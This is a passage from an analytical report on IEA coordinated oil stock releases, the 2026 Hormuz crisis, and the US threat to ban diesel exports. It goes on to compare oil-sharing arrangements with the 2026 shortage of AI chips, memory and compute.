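| United Kingdom | 120 | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| Canada | 115 | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| 17 other countries | 342 | 89 | 214 | 39 |
| Total | 2,495 | 1,986 | 314 | 80 |

The United States promised 57 per cent of the oil from stocks, although it had accounted for only a third of members' imports in 1987. Contributions generally follow consumption, so a country that produces much of its own oil contributes a larger share than it imports. Australia, Spain, Sweden and Turkey offered no stocks. No member opposed the plan, so any reluctance could show only in what countries offered, though some may have had little oil to spare.

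Buyers took only part of the oil on offer. The United States offered more than 4 million tonnes of crude (roughly 30 million barrels) and sold about half. German companies took about half of the 650,000 tonnes of oil products offered to them. Japan instead reduced the amount of oil its companies had to keep in stock by four days' worth of imports, which freed 1.4 million tonnes for them to use.

Peter Huggins, a senior IEA official, argued that the amount offered mattered more than the amount delivered because the offer reassured buyers. This is plausible, since buyers have less reason to hoard when they can see a reserve. But the low uptake is also consistent with Steeg's statement on 17 January that the market was comfortably supplied. Members were offering oil that few people urgently needed, so we can learn little from the episode about whether they would give it up in a real shortage.

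Prices had fallen back towards normal by the time the Board ended the plan on 6 March. The agency's own expert group thought that the allies' early military success had been decisive and that the plan had also had a significant calming effect. The military campaign and the plan began on the same day, so it is hard to separate their effects.

### Katrina, Libya and Ukraine

Members released stocks in September 2005, when hurricanes in the Gulf of Mexico cut supply by up to 1.5 million barrels a day. They had not done so in the winter of 2002–03, when a strike in Venezuela cut supply by up to 2.6 million barrels a day and war in Iraq then cut it by up to 2.3 million. The agency also considers how long a loss may last and how much extra oil producers can supply, so importers cannot predict from the size of a loss alone whether members will release stocks.

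On 2 September 2005, after Hurricane Katrina, all 26 members agreed to make 60 million barrels available, enough to cover the peak loss for 40 days. About 29 million came from public stocks, which governments or special agencies hold only for emergencies. Members provided another 23 million by lowering the amount companies had to store. Extra production accounted for 11 per cent of the total, and demand restraint for only 2 per cent.

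Almost half of the oil from stocks was already refined, which helped because the storms had damaged refineries as well as oil rigs. The IEA called the release a success. But lowering a stock requirement only allows a company to use its oil, so the figure of 23 million barrels does not measure how much was delivered.

In June 2011 members agreed to release another 60 million barrels because civil war had interrupted Libya's oil exports for months. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, they agreed in March to release 62.7 million barrels and in April to release another 120 million. The 2022 total of 182.7 million was a record until the release of March 2026, as Xu (2026) reported in *IEA launches record strategic oil release as Middle East war disrupts supply*. The United States promised about half of the oil in each of the 2011 and 2022 releases.

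Economists estimating how much a release lowers the price have to guess what the price would have been without it. If the oil promised in 2022 had reached the market evenly over six months, it would have added about 1 million barrels a day, or 1 per cent of world consumption. With the elasticity of 0.1 used earlier, that would have lowered the price by about 10 per cent. The effect would have been smaller if buyers had stored the oil or producers had cut output in response, and larger if the announcement had also discouraged hoarding.

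Demand restraint was a small part of the 1991 plan and almost absent in 2005, partly because governments could not agree on how well it worked. GAO's *Effectiveness of Members' Oil Stocks and Demand Restraint Measures* (1989) describes a study for the US Energy Department by the consultancy Charles River Associates. The study estimated that, after a 12 per cent loss of supply, measures such as lower speed limits, weekend driving bans and eventually rationing would cut other members' oil use by an average of 2.4 per cent over six months, when the treaty would have required 10 per cent. An IEA official called the estimate unrealistic because it assumed that governments would delay the strictest measures, and Dutch and West German studies contradicted it. The effect of a driving ban is harder to measure than sales from stocks, because governments have to estimate how much oil people would have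 used without the ban.

### Did members hold the stocks they had promised?

Most members met the 90-day requirement, but a few fell well short. In October 1984 six members had less than 90 days of stocks. Four were at least 10 days short and had generally been below 90 days since early 1983 or before. In January 1988 three members fell short, with 42, 75 and 82 days. These three accounted for about 6 per cent of the group's required reserves, so their failure did little direct harm to the others.

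Oil & Gas Journal reported in 1999 that the American and German governments were rebuilding stocks they had allowed to fall below 90 days. The American figure probably covered only government stocks, because company oil had kept the official U.S. total far above 90 days in the 1980s. Australia is a clearer case, because it fell below the 90-day requirement in 2012 and was still below it ten years later.

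The agency publishes each country's stock level every month. Officials from other members also review each country's emergency plans, now every five years, and make recommendations, but cannot impose penalties. John Mitchell of the Royal Institute of International Affairs, a London research institute, told Oil & Gas Journal that the agency relied on "moral pressure" and on reassuring governments that their competitors were doing the same. Australia's long shortfall suggests that moral pressure may not be enough when stocks are expensive.

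The official figures also make members look better prepared than they are, because they count companies' working stocks. In January 1987 the 18 members that were net oil importers had 165 days of stocks by the treaty's measure. GAO left out working stocks and any oil that companies held voluntarily, and found 76 days. Twelve of the 18 had less than 60 days.

| Measure of stocks, January 1987 | 18 importing members (days of net imports) | United States (days of net imports) |
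|---|---|---|
| Treaty measure | 165 | 263 |
| IEA's estimate without working stocks | 89 | 126 |
| GAO's estimate of emergency stocks only | 76 | 93 |

GAO's figure may be too low, because companies might sell some of the oil they hold beyond what governments require. But governments cannot rely on this oil, because companies might keep it if they expect prices to rise. Even the required stocks are hard to check, since companies usually mix them with their commercial oil. The agency did not know which governments audited these stocks.

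In October 1986 the United States proposed that every member commit to holding 90 days of stocks that its government could control, excluding working stocks. The proposal got little support. GAO estimated that 15 members would together have needed another 289 million barrels, which would have cost $7.5 billion for the oil and storage and then $1.5 billion a year. The annual cost would have averaged only $3.65 per person, but many governments were trying to reduce spending and thought they could cut oil consumption instead.

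Members have since moved some way towards the American position. Public stocks grew from 24 per cent of all oil stocks in member countries in 1984 to more than 37 per cent, or 1.6 billion barrels, at the end of 2010. Released at 2 million barrels a day, they would last more than two years.

### Large importers outside the agency

In 1979 IEA members used about three-quarters of the oil consumed outside the communist countries. They now use less than half of the world's oil, mainly because consumption has grown so much in China, India and other developing economies. These countries benefit from members' stock releases but have no treaty duty to contribute.

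Importers that aren't members can also reduce the effect of a stock release by buying oil for their own reserves. If members release 2 million barrels a day while other importers put an extra 1 million into storage, only half of the released oil is left to ease the shortage.

The agency has therefore tried to bring the largest of these importers into its emergency planning. It had signed cooperation memoranda with China and India by 1999, and officials from both have attended some of its committee and board meetings since 2006. It held joint emergency exercises with India in 2012 and China in 2015. Both countries now belong to its Association programme, which promotes emergency stocks and preparation for major disruptions without imposing the duties of membership.

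The agency and the Association countries have also set up emergency hotlines. During a disruption, the agency asks whether these governments, which are free to refuse, can put oil on the market or at least avoid stockpiling while members release their stocks.

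## Did members share or hoard in the 2026 Hormuz crisis?

The biggest coordinated stock release so far came in 2026. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran, which responded by effectively closing the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow passage between the Persian Gulf and the open sea. The IEA had rehearsed a partial blockage of the same strait in 1983. The 2026 shortage lasted most of the year.

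### The size of the loss

Before the war the world used about 101 million barrels of oil a day, according to 2 News' *Oil Prices*. By mid-May Gulf producers had shut down more than 14 million barrels a day of production, almost three times the exports Iran lost in 1979. KeyFacts Energy's *A Deepening Crisis in Oil Markets and Beyond* (2026), which draws on the agency's monthly report, put the producers' total losses at more than 1 billion barrels, even though Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had redirected some exports.

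The average loss over the whole period was smaller. From March to September, world supply was about 8 million barrels a day lower than a year earlier, according to the agency figures in Xinhua's *Global oil market expected to return to surplus in Q4* (2026). That is roughly 8 per cent of pre-war consumption, about twice the net percentage shortfall of 1979. The total loss over those seven months was about 1.7 billion barrels.

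### What members promised in March

On 11 March, eleven days after the attack, the 32 members agreed to put 400 million barrels on the market, more than twice the 2022 record. Xinhua's *IEA members support accelerating release of about 100 mln barrels of oil* (2026) notes that the vote was unanimous. After the invasion of Kuwait in 1990, members had waited more than five months to act. Even so, 400 million barrels would replace less than a quarter of the oil the world lost by the end of September.

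Total commitments rose as governments sent in their plans. A regional table from the IEA (2026) added up to 412 million barrels by 15 March. A later country-by-country table from the IEA (2026) adds up to 426 million, and the agency warned that the details could still change.

| Country or group | Contribution (million barrels) | Form |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 172.2 | Crude from the government reserve |
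| 20 European Union countries | 91.7 | Mostly refined products, from public and company stocks |
| Japan | 79.8 | 54.0 of crude from public stocks, 25.8 of products from company stocks |
| Canada | 23.6 | Extra crude production |
| South Korea | 22.5 | Not yet specified |
| United Kingdom | 14.0 | Company stocks, mostly products |
| Turkey | 11.7 | Company stocks, mostly products |
| Australia, Mexico, New Zealand and Norway | 10.7 | Public and company stocks, and extra production in Mexico |
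| Total | 426.2 | |

The other two members, Slovakia and Switzerland, are not in the agency's table. The United States promised 40 per cent of the oil, less than its share of about half in 2011 and 2022.

Some of these contributions required little sacrifice. Canada and Mexico offered only extra production, which a producer would want to sell anyway with crude above $100 a barrel. Another 119 million barrels were to come from lower stock requirements, so delivery depended on whether companies chose to release the oil. The firmest commitment was the 280 million barrels from public stocks, and the United States and Japan supplied about four-fifths of that.

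The mix of fuels that members contributed mattered later, because a country short of diesel gains little from extra crude if refineries cannot process it. The United States contributed only crude, while European members offered mostly refined products such as diesel.

### How quickly the oil arrived

Members in Asia and Oceania were to start releasing oil immediately, and those in Europe and the Americas from the end of March. In May the agency's executive director, Fatih Birol, told reporters the release was adding 2.5 million barrels a day to the market. He warned that the reserves "are not endless", according to The News' *IEA chief warns commercial oil inventories are depleting rapidly* (2026).

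The IEA announced on 21 July that members had released about 290 million barrels. That is an average of 2.2 million a day since the March decision. Deliveries then slowed to an average of less than half a million barrels a day, bringing the total to only about 325 million by 7 October.

This slowdown came at a bad time. The agency had warned in July that fighting was escalating and that diesel and petrol markets were considerably tighter than crude markets, because refineries had recovered less than crude deliveries. By late September diesel prices were at record highs in the United States and Europe.

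On 7 October, members' governments still held about 1.1 billion barrels in public emergency stocks, including more than 200 million barrels of diesel. At the spring rate of release, those stocks would have lasted well over a year. But no government knew how long the war would last, and some had little confidence in their own reserves. Occhino (2026) reported in *The IEA wants to empty its oil reserves faster* that a US federal watchdog had found that the American reserve was ageing and shrinking and had no target size.

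### Why did the sharing rules stay unused?

The agency appears not to have used the treaty's compulsory cuts in consumption or its sharing formula in 2026, though the evidence is indirect. It counts the March decision as its sixth collective action, in the same series as the stock releases of 1991 to 2022. The published plan consists entirely of oil from stocks and extra production. It includes no finding by the Secretariat that a trigger had been reached, no required cut in consumption and no claim by one country on another's oil.

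The loss was large enough to make sharing a serious possibility. If it had fallen evenly on all countries, members would have lost about 8 per cent of their oil on average between March and September, just over the 7 per cent trigger. In May, when Gulf producers had shut down production equal to 14 per cent of world consumption, the loss might have reached the higher trigger of 12 per cent.

The stock release may have kept members below the trigger, since the 1995 decision has the Secretariat take planned releases into account. Members use a little under half of the world's oil, or perhaps 45 million barrels a day, so a release of 2.5 million barrels a day covers between 5 and 6 per cent of their consumption. That would cut the average loss from 8 per cent to less than 3 per cent. In the worst weeks, when the loss was 14 per cent, it would still leave more than 8 per cent, so the release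 doesn't clearly explain why members stayed below the trigger then. This calculation also assumes that the released oil stayed with members, although anyone could buy it.

The formula would also have been unattractive to the United States. Under it, a country that produces as much oil as it uses, and loses none of it, must cut consumption by 7 per cent and hand over everything it saves. If the group lost 12 per cent of its supply, that country would hand over 10 per cent of its consumption. The American government could avoid this by selling crude from its reserve, which did not require drivers or factories to use less.

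Importers could also still buy oil if they paid enough. Europe made up for lost Gulf supplies partly by importing more American diesel. In this respect the market shared the loss, much as critics of the formula had predicted in the 1980s, but it could do so only as long as exporting governments let the cargoes leave. These explanations are inferred from the rules and the figures, and they could all be true at once.

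### Did members use less oil?

World oil demand was 5 million barrels a day lower in the second quarter than a year earlier, and 3.8 million lower in the third. The agency expected a fall of 2.7 million in the fourth. These world totals do not show which members saved oil or what any government's measures achieved.

Governments probably deserve little credit for the fall in demand. According to Xinhua, the agency blamed weak demand mainly on the disruption to Gulf exports of refined products and liquefied petroleum gas. It also said that high prices, electric vehicles and more efficient engines were slowing the recovery in demand for road fuel. Demand restraint made up an eighth of the members' 1991 plan, but their March 2026 plan attributed no oil to it.

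At least one large member, the United States, was planning to make fuel cheaper. In early October the White House was preparing an order to let more people use red-dyed diesel, which is exempt from fuel tax, according to The Straits Times' *G-7 countries agree on release of diesel and oil stocks* (2026). A tax cut lowers fuel bills for truckers and farmers, but it also gives them less reason to save diesel. If many countries cut fuel taxes in a shortage, most of the benefit would go to sellers, because buyers would compete for the same limited supply.

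### Was anyone hoarding?

The simplest check for hoarding is the total amount of oil in storage, which suggests that 2026 did not repeat 1979. IEA members added 387 million barrels to their stocks during the 1979 shortage. In 2026 world stocks fell by 129 million barrels in March and another 117 million in April, according to Daily Sabah's *Countries tapping into oil stocks at record pace* (2026). That is about 4 million barrels a day, more than the emergency release alone could explain. In May Birol said that commercial stocks would last only a few more weeks.

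Importers as a group were not adding to the shortage by building stocks, although world totals don't show whether any one country was filling its tanks while others emptied theirs. Companies may have had little chance to build stocks, since they needed the oil to supply their customers.

Stocks began to grow again in October, rising by 52 million barrels. Gulf exports had recovered faster than demand, and supply exceeded demand for the first time since the war began, so the increase is not a sign of panic buying.

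Keeping oil can also be a form of hoarding, but the record on this is less clear. Importers still had to meet their 90-day requirement, and renewed attacks on Saudi energy facilities in October gave governments another reason for caution. Keeping oil that a government had promised to release in March is harder to excuse.

Export limits were a more visible problem, and countries outside the agency were the first to impose them. Russia banned diesel exports after Ukrainian drones hit its refineries. China suspended most of its oil-product exports for October, according to *Risks of Limiting Diesel Exports* (Passmore, 2026), though this is weaker evidence because it is a briefing on a personal website. Neither country is an IEA member or had promised the agency to keep exporting. Europe did not buy Russian diesel, but Turkey and Latin American countries did, and the ban forced them to compete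 with Europe for other supplies.

At their June summit in Evian, the leaders of the Group of Seven (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Britain and the United States) called on all countries to avoid arbitrary export restrictions, as Europe Sun's *G7 leaders call for resilient global growth* reported. Three months later, the American president was threatening to restrict exports.

### The threat to stop American diesel

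The average price of diesel in the United States reached a record $6.52 a gallon on 22 September. The same day, President Donald Trump said he supported a ban on diesel exports, and he repeated the threat within a week. The United States is the world's largest producer and exporter of diesel (Gonzalez, 2026, *Trump threatens diesel export ban again*), so buyers had to take the threat seriously.

Trump's administration warned the European Union that the United States might stop exporting diesel if the EU did not draw on its emergency stocks of the fuel. Europe had become more dependent on diesel from American refiners during the war. The United States wanted European governments to release their stored diesel because it could not easily meet demand from its own reserve, since everything it had pledged in March was crude.

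A US ban on diesel exports would probably have hurt Americans too. Refineries make diesel together with petrol and jet fuel, and can change the proportions only within limits. If they could not export their surplus diesel, their tanks would fill and they would have to process less crude, so they would make less petrol and jet fuel. *Why Trump banning diesel exports would upset the U.S. oil sector* (Blum, 2026) concluded that a ban would eventually raise all fuel prices, including diesel.

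Trump and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, spoke by phone overnight before a G7 video conference on the morning of 2 October, according to CBS News' *Trump says Europe has agreed to release "massive amount" of diesel oil* (2026). The Straits Times reported that European Union governments discussed a French proposal that day under which Europe would supply 50 million barrels of diesel and IEA members would match that amount with crude. The diesel would have been about 17 per cent of the Union's emergency stocks of diesel and similar fuels.

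The G7 then announced a release of 100 million barrels of crude and fuel over four months, with a "substantial" amount of diesel in the first 20 days. It did not give a figure for diesel or divide the total between countries. Its members also agreed not to restrict energy exports to each other and promised to coordinate refinery maintenance so that too many plants did not close at once (G7, 2026).

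Trump dropped the threat the same day. He told reporters that "we were never going to do it", according to the Associated Press's *After threatening to ban U.S. exports of diesel fuel* (2026). But he had said several times in the previous two weeks that he was considering a ban.

### How much of the oil was new?

Traders could not tell whether the 100 million barrels were in addition to the March pledge. Analysts at the consultancy Energy Aspects called the announcement "a political statement rather than a specific and binding commitment" and thought the large figure was meant to persuade Trump.

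On 7 October the agency said that finishing the announced releases quickly could bring roughly 100 million barrels to market. *IEA to accelerate oil reserve release* (Abnett and Hansen, 2026) reports that some governments and analysts said this was not necessarily a new intervention of that size. They appear to have been largely right. By the revised March figures, members had promised 426 million barrels and had released 325 million, which left 101 million. The G7 leaders also wrote that they would "implement our commitments", which fits an old promise better than a new one.

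The 7 October agreement did change the timing of releases and the type of fuel. IEA members decided to complete their releases as soon as possible and put diesel first where they could. Four days later Birol wrote to governments, asking those that were behind to speed up and all of them to consider releasing more diesel. Hürriyet Daily News' *IEA urges faster diesel releases as supplies tighten* reported that the request for more diesel included countries that had already kept their March promises.

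By the time the Governing Board met on 15 October, members had released about 330 million barrels, according to Xinhua's *IEA says total oil stock releases to exceed 400 mln barrels* (2026). At the meeting, they agreed to release the remaining 100 million or so promptly. Some had already released more than they had pledged and others planned to, so the final total would be about 430 million barrels, only slightly more than the revised March figure.

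The Board's plans included releasing more than 20 million barrels of diesel "as soon as possible", well below the 50 million in the French proposal. That was less than the world uses in a day, according to RYT9's *IEA เผยประเทศสมาชิกเตรียมระบายน้ำมันดีเซลกว่า 20 ล้านบาร์เรล*. Over the G7's 20 days, the release would have added about 1 million barrels a day, a useful amount for a few weeks, but the Board set no deadline.

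Markets at first reacted modestly to reports of the G7 discussions. American diesel futures fell by about 3 per cent and European ones by almost 6 per cent. North Sea crude then dropped from a peak of $136 a barrel in early October to about $93 in mid-November, according to Yicai's *国际能源署：全球石油供应逐步恢复 柴油供应仍紧张* (2026). Gulf exports were recovering at the same time, so most of that fall probably had little to do with the G7. European diesel was still 77 per cent more expensive than before the war.

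On 13 November, three weeks after the G7's first 20 days had ended, the agency was still describing the faster diesel release as a bridge for the coming months, until refineries recovered. The work was therefore unfinished, though this does not prove that members missed the target for those 20 days.

### Enforcement or coercion?

The American threat can be seen as enforcement. The treaty contains no penalties, and the agency could only ask governments to hurry. Members had approved the March release unanimously, then let deliveries nearly stop while prices rose. The United States had promised far more oil than any other member. Within weeks of its threat, members had agreed to finish the release and favour diesel, and most of the oil they agreed to supply was oil they already owed.

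But the threatened general export ban would have punished every buyer of American diesel, including countries that had kept their promises and Latin American countries that had made none. European Union countries had pledged 92 million barrels in total, so even if they had delivered nothing since March, other members, possibly including the United States, must have owed some of the missing 100 million.

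The timing also suggests a domestic motive. Trump's approval rating was at a record low of 32 per cent, and congressional elections were due on 3 November. Michael Lynch of the Energy Policy Research Foundation, an American research institution, told the Associated Press that European releases could reduce demand for American exports and lower US diesel prices by 25 to 50 cents a gallon. American voters would have benefited from a general release too, but the White House campaign focused on diesel, the fuel causing them the most trouble. *Europe Calls White House Diesel Pressure Campaign "Blackmail"* (Ewan Scott, 2026) reported that the campaign had caused fury in Europe.

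The United States' actions are therefore better described as coercion, even though the result looked partly like enforcement. An enforcer would have identified the members that were behind and aimed the penalty at them. Still, the outcome was closer to a trade than a surrender. Stored diesel went to market, and in return the Europeans kept access to American supplies, because the G7's promise not to restrict exports also applied to the United States.

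The threat may still make the next release harder. Governments release emergency oil more willingly if they expect to be able to buy replacements. A European government that has seen its main foreign supplier threaten to stop exports has a good reason to keep more diesel for itself.

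## How does a shortage of AI chips differ from a shortage of oil?

The oil shortage of 2026 began with a war. The world was also short of AI chips that year, because demand grew faster than production. Nobody had cut off the supply, and manufacturers were making chips faster than ever.

### How scarce are AI chips?

An AI chip combines two main kinds of silicon. Logic does the calculations, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory chips, supplies it with data. Manufacturers make both on silicon discs called wafers and then join them in a step called advanced packaging. The finished chips go into data centres, which need a lot of electricity. A shortage at any of these stages limits how much compute companies can add.

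Electricity was the usual limit on AI companies' computing power in 2024 and 2025. By 2026 the limit was chip production, according to *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes roughly 90 per cent of the world's most advanced chips, including those designed by the American company Nvidia. TSMC's production lines for 3-nanometre chips, which include the newest AI chips, ran at about 70 per cent of capacity in early 2025. Since late that year they have run at around 100 per cent or more, partly because TSMC has delayed maintenance.

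In April 2026 TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, did not expect supply to meet demand until 2027. That now looks optimistic, because *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박* (박, 2026) reported in October that the company expected supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026. TSMC had checked whether its customers had the money, buildings and power to use the chips, and still found more demand than it could meet. It plans to double its output of 2-nanometre chips in 2027. But *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (郑, 2026) reported that Wei could not tell whether the gap between supply and demand would grow or shrink, because customers kept raising their orders.

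Memory is also scarce. It comes mainly from three companies, Samsung and SK hynix in South Korea and Micron in the United States. A gigabyte of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the kind used in AI chips, takes three to four times as many wafers as a gigabyte of ordinary memory, so making more HBM leaves less memory for phones and computers. Some memory prices rose by more than 600 per cent in 2025. In October 2026 SK hynix said customers wanted more than twice as much HBM as it could supply (권 and 박, 2026, *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청*). Some customers were switching to stacks with fewer layers to build more AI chips from the same amount of memory. SK hynix expects the shortage to last through 2030 (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*).

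In the spring, CNAS quoted industry analysts who called packaging "tight but easing", but it was still in short supply in September, according to Chen (2026) in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*. In December, EconoTimes' *Broadcom Needs More TSMC Wafer Supply as AI Demand Exceeds Chip Capacity* (2026) reported that Broadcom, which designs AI chips for Google, also lacked optical parts and circuit boards. A shortage of cheap parts can hold up expensive products, as it did in 2021, when carmakers had to leave cars unfinished because they lacked chips that cost a few dollars.

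Electricity still limits some companies and countries. *The Compute Coalition*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), estimates that an AI data centre takes about two years from approval to first operation in the United States, and two to three years in most of the other countries it examined. A country that received extra chips might therefore have nowhere to run them.

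### How suppliers ration chips

AI chips have become more expensive, as oil does in a shortage, but suppliers also choose whom to serve. TSMC reportedly refused requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for more capacity. It has reserved some capacity for Apple and other customers with a long record of steady orders, even at lower prices. TSMC worries that demand for AI may collapse after it has paid for new factories. Memory makers share this fear because earlier booms and busts drove most of their competitors out of business.

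Customers book much of the chipmaking capacity years ahead. By May 2026 they had booked TSMC's 2-nanometre production through 2028, and all the capacity of an Arizona factory that TSMC had not started to build. SK hynix has agreements with 14 large customers for more than half of its production capacity in 2027 and 2028. These agreements usually last five years, set a price range and require deposits, and some customers have asked for longer terms. Including deals still under negotiation, the company regards its memory as effectively sold out through 2029.

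Nvidia also orders supplies far in advance. *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (secwatch.observer, 2026) reports that its supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion. Nvidia's cost of sales was about $29 billion in the latest quarter, so at that rate the commitments would last more than three years. They will probably run out sooner, because Nvidia's sales doubled in the past year.

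A buyer without a contract cannot always get chips by paying more. CNAS found that contracts often tie up so much logic and memory production that extra capacity is unavailable at any price. In June the wait for an order of 1,000 AI chips was 12 to 15 months, according to an unnamed research note quoted in 中财网's *B200租金暴涨94% AI算力荒延续* (2026). In this respect, the chip market resembles the oil market of the 1970s more than today's oil market. Critics of oil sharing assumed that a refiner could bid for another cargo, which chip buyers often cannot do because no spare supply is for sale.

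Computing time is easier to buy at short notice than chips. Companies rent it by the hour or on one- and two-year contracts, but the hourly market is thin. In mid-October an hour on an H100, an older Nvidia chip, cost $2.74 in an index of actual deals, while the median advertised price was $3.53, based on only 36 listings, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). An hour on the newer B200 cost about $5.10 in June, when the research note also found that all on-demand capacity had sold out. In late November the price was $9.52, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The two B200 prices may come from different measures, so they show only roughly how much the price rose.

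Chip buyers hoard too. After the Covid-19 pandemic began, many ordered more chips than they needed to be sure of getting enough. Manufacturers expanded to meet these orders and ended up with too much capacity. Suppliers are now more careful. TSMC has sent staff to inspect power supplies and data-centre construction in the United States, and SK hynix asks for deposits. These measures make it harder to place a false order, but a rich company can still order more than it will need.

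### Lost deliveries and installed chips

A country uses up its oil and needs more every day, but a chip can work for years. Suppose the world has 10 million AI chips installed and manufacturers deliver another million each quarter. If deliveries fall by 30 per cent, the existing chips keep working and the installed total grows by 7 per cent in the first quarter instead of 10. The table compares this with a 30 per cent loss of oil, before anyone draws on stocks.

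| | Planned | With 30 per cent of deliveries lost | Shortfall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil available each day (units) | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| Chips installed after one quarter (millions) | 11 | 10.7 | 2.7 |
| Chips installed after one year (millions) | 14 | 12.8 | 8.6 |

The real industry is growing much faster than in the simple example. According to CNAS, production of AI compute is more than tripling each year. If installed compute were due to triple in a year and 30 per cent of the additions never arrived, it would grow to 2.4 times its starting level. That is 20 per cent less than planned, so existing chips offer less protection than the example suggests.

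Chips already installed also protect some countries much better than others. If deliveries fell by 30 per cent, a country that had 100,000 chips and expected another 100,000 this quarter would end up 15 per cent short of its plan. A country with no chips yet would be 30 per cent short. A company planning a frontier training run, which means training a model at least as capable as any so far, may also suffer more than most because it needs many recent chips working together. OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, was running about 100,000 of them by December 2025. Older chips scattered across several countries would be a poor substitute.

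Companies can get more out of the chips they have. Meta is keeping some older data centres running longer than planned because it cannot get new servers fast enough. In March 2026 the AI company Anthropic tightened limits on the use of its Claude models at busy times. These steps resemble demand restraint in an oil crisis, but the companies took them for commercial reasons.

A chip shortage therefore causes damage more slowly than an oil shortage, but it may last longer. Oil producers with idle wells can raise output quickly, and in early 1979 other countries soon replaced more than half of Iran's lost exports. A new chip factory takes two to four years to build. The manufacturers also cut their investment in 2023 and 2024, so they have little spare capacity now.

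### What an idle chip costs

Stored oil remains useful, but a stored chip falls behind newer ones. CNAS cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the performance a dollar buys in AI hardware improves by about 30 per cent a year. If an old chip is worth only what equal performance costs in a new one, it loses about 23 per cent of its value in a year. In 90 days it loses:

1 − 1.3^(−90/365) ≈ 6 per cent

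Emergency oil may stay in storage for much longer than 90 days. By the same calculation, chips left unused for three years would lose more than half their value.

During a shortage, old chips may not become cheaper. By June 2026, the hourly price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract had risen from $1.70 to $2.35. The larger cost of storing a chip is then the rental income it could have earned. At October's price of $2.74 an hour, an H100 in constant use would earn about $5,900 in 90 days, before electricity and other running costs.

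Some of that income may only be postponed, since an unused chip may last longer. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled a 100-megawatt American data centre that would bring in nearly $200 million a month at full capacity. A three-month delay in opening it would postpone almost $600 million of revenue but lower the project's lifetime value by only about $178 million, or just under 2 per cent. In the model, chips typically arrive near the end of construction. The loss could be higher for chips already bought, which would age during the delay.

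Companies therefore have good reason to install chips as soon as they get them. Hoarding is more likely to show up in contracts for future production and in computing time that owners keep for themselves than in warehouses.

### Swapping chips and lending computing time

One oil product can't always replace another. In 2026, Europe needed diesel, but the American reserve held only crude. AI chips can be even harder to swap. Software written for Nvidia's chips may need a lot of work before it runs well on Google's, and large groups of chips also need suitable networking equipment.

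The wafers, memory and packaging that go into AI chips are easier to redirect than the chips themselves. In March 2026, when uncertainty over regulation held up sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, the company moved its TSMC capacity to a newer product that American customers had ordered. But a country that needs compute now would have to wait for the new chips and then install them.

Computing time can cross borders much faster than oil, because a user in one country can run a program on chips in another without moving any hardware. Suppose country A lends country B the use of 10,000 B200 chips for 90 days, or 21.6 million chip-hours, worth about $206 million at the late November price. B would have burned a shipment of oil, but A gets full use of its chips back after the 90 days, although it has lost the work they could have done in that time.

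When all its chips are busy, a country that lends computing time to another has to stop some of its own work. The borrower may have to send data abroad, which privacy or secrecy laws could forbid. The lender can also cut off access at any moment, whereas a country could keep oil that had already arrived.

Loans also suit small tasks better than large ones. A hospital or university that needs a few hundred chips could use almost any suitable data centre. A frontier training run needs far more, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that even a 100-megawatt data centre is no longer large enough for one. Several small loans from different countries would be hard to combine for a single run.

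### Who controls the supply?

Oil importers created the IEA partly to protect themselves from producers outside it. Most of the important chip suppliers, by contrast, are in countries that could belong to a chip-sharing agreement. American companies design most of the leading chips, TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and South Korean and American companies supply the memory. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and Japanese companies supply other equipment and materials. The United States, South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan already belong to the IEA.

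The suppliers' governments could help direct chips to members in need, which the IEA could never ask of Saudi Arabia or Iran. But they could also keep chips for their own companies. A member of a sharing agreement can cut off supplies too, as the United States threatened to do with diesel exports in 2026. Because the companies depend on each other's products, a cut-off at one stage could stop production everywhere. Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* that TSMC itself is using its bargaining power more openly.

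Depending on one manufacturer creates a danger that oil importers have never faced. At the worst point of the Hormuz crisis, Gulf producers had shut down output equal to about 14 per cent of world oil consumption. If TSMC stopped production, the world would lose roughly 90 per cent of its supply of the most advanced chips, and no other company could replace them quickly. In the earlier example, losing 90 per cent of deliveries would cut growth from 10 per cent a quarter to 1 per cent, leaving hardly any new chips to share.

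### Who has the compute?

IEA members together use less than half of the world's oil. By contrast, the United States alone hosted about 75 per cent of the world's high-performance AI compute in 2025, while the European Union had less than 5 per cent, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. Google holds about a quarter of the world's AI computing power. Australia, Italy and South Korea had no publicly known large AI chip clusters in operation.

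These figures partly exaggerate how unequal the use of AI is. When someone in Italy uses an American AI service, the chips running it may be in Texas. American companies also build many data centres abroad. But in a shortage, the company and the government of the country where the chips are located decide who can use them.

Most new chips go to a few large buyers. The biggest cloud companies, often called hyperscalers, accounted for 56 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre sales in its latest quarter ($60.1 billion of $107.6 billion). To save oil, a government has to persuade or compel millions of drivers and businesses to use less. A dozen or so companies could save a lot of compute, and officials could monitor them much more easily. Those companies would strongly resist, however, because compute helps them build better models, which bring in more customers and the revenue to buy more compute.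 A company that held back could fall behind its competitors.

### Which differences help sharing?

Sharing chips would be easier to organise than sharing oil because lost deliveries take effect more slowly. Existing chips would keep working, so a sharing agreement could take longer to start than the IEA's 24 days without much harm. Once it started, members could give each other remote access to chips instead of waiting for shipments. The IEA struggled to get reliable figures on oil. A chip agreement would have fewer large suppliers and users to monitor, but it would need access to their confidential contracts.

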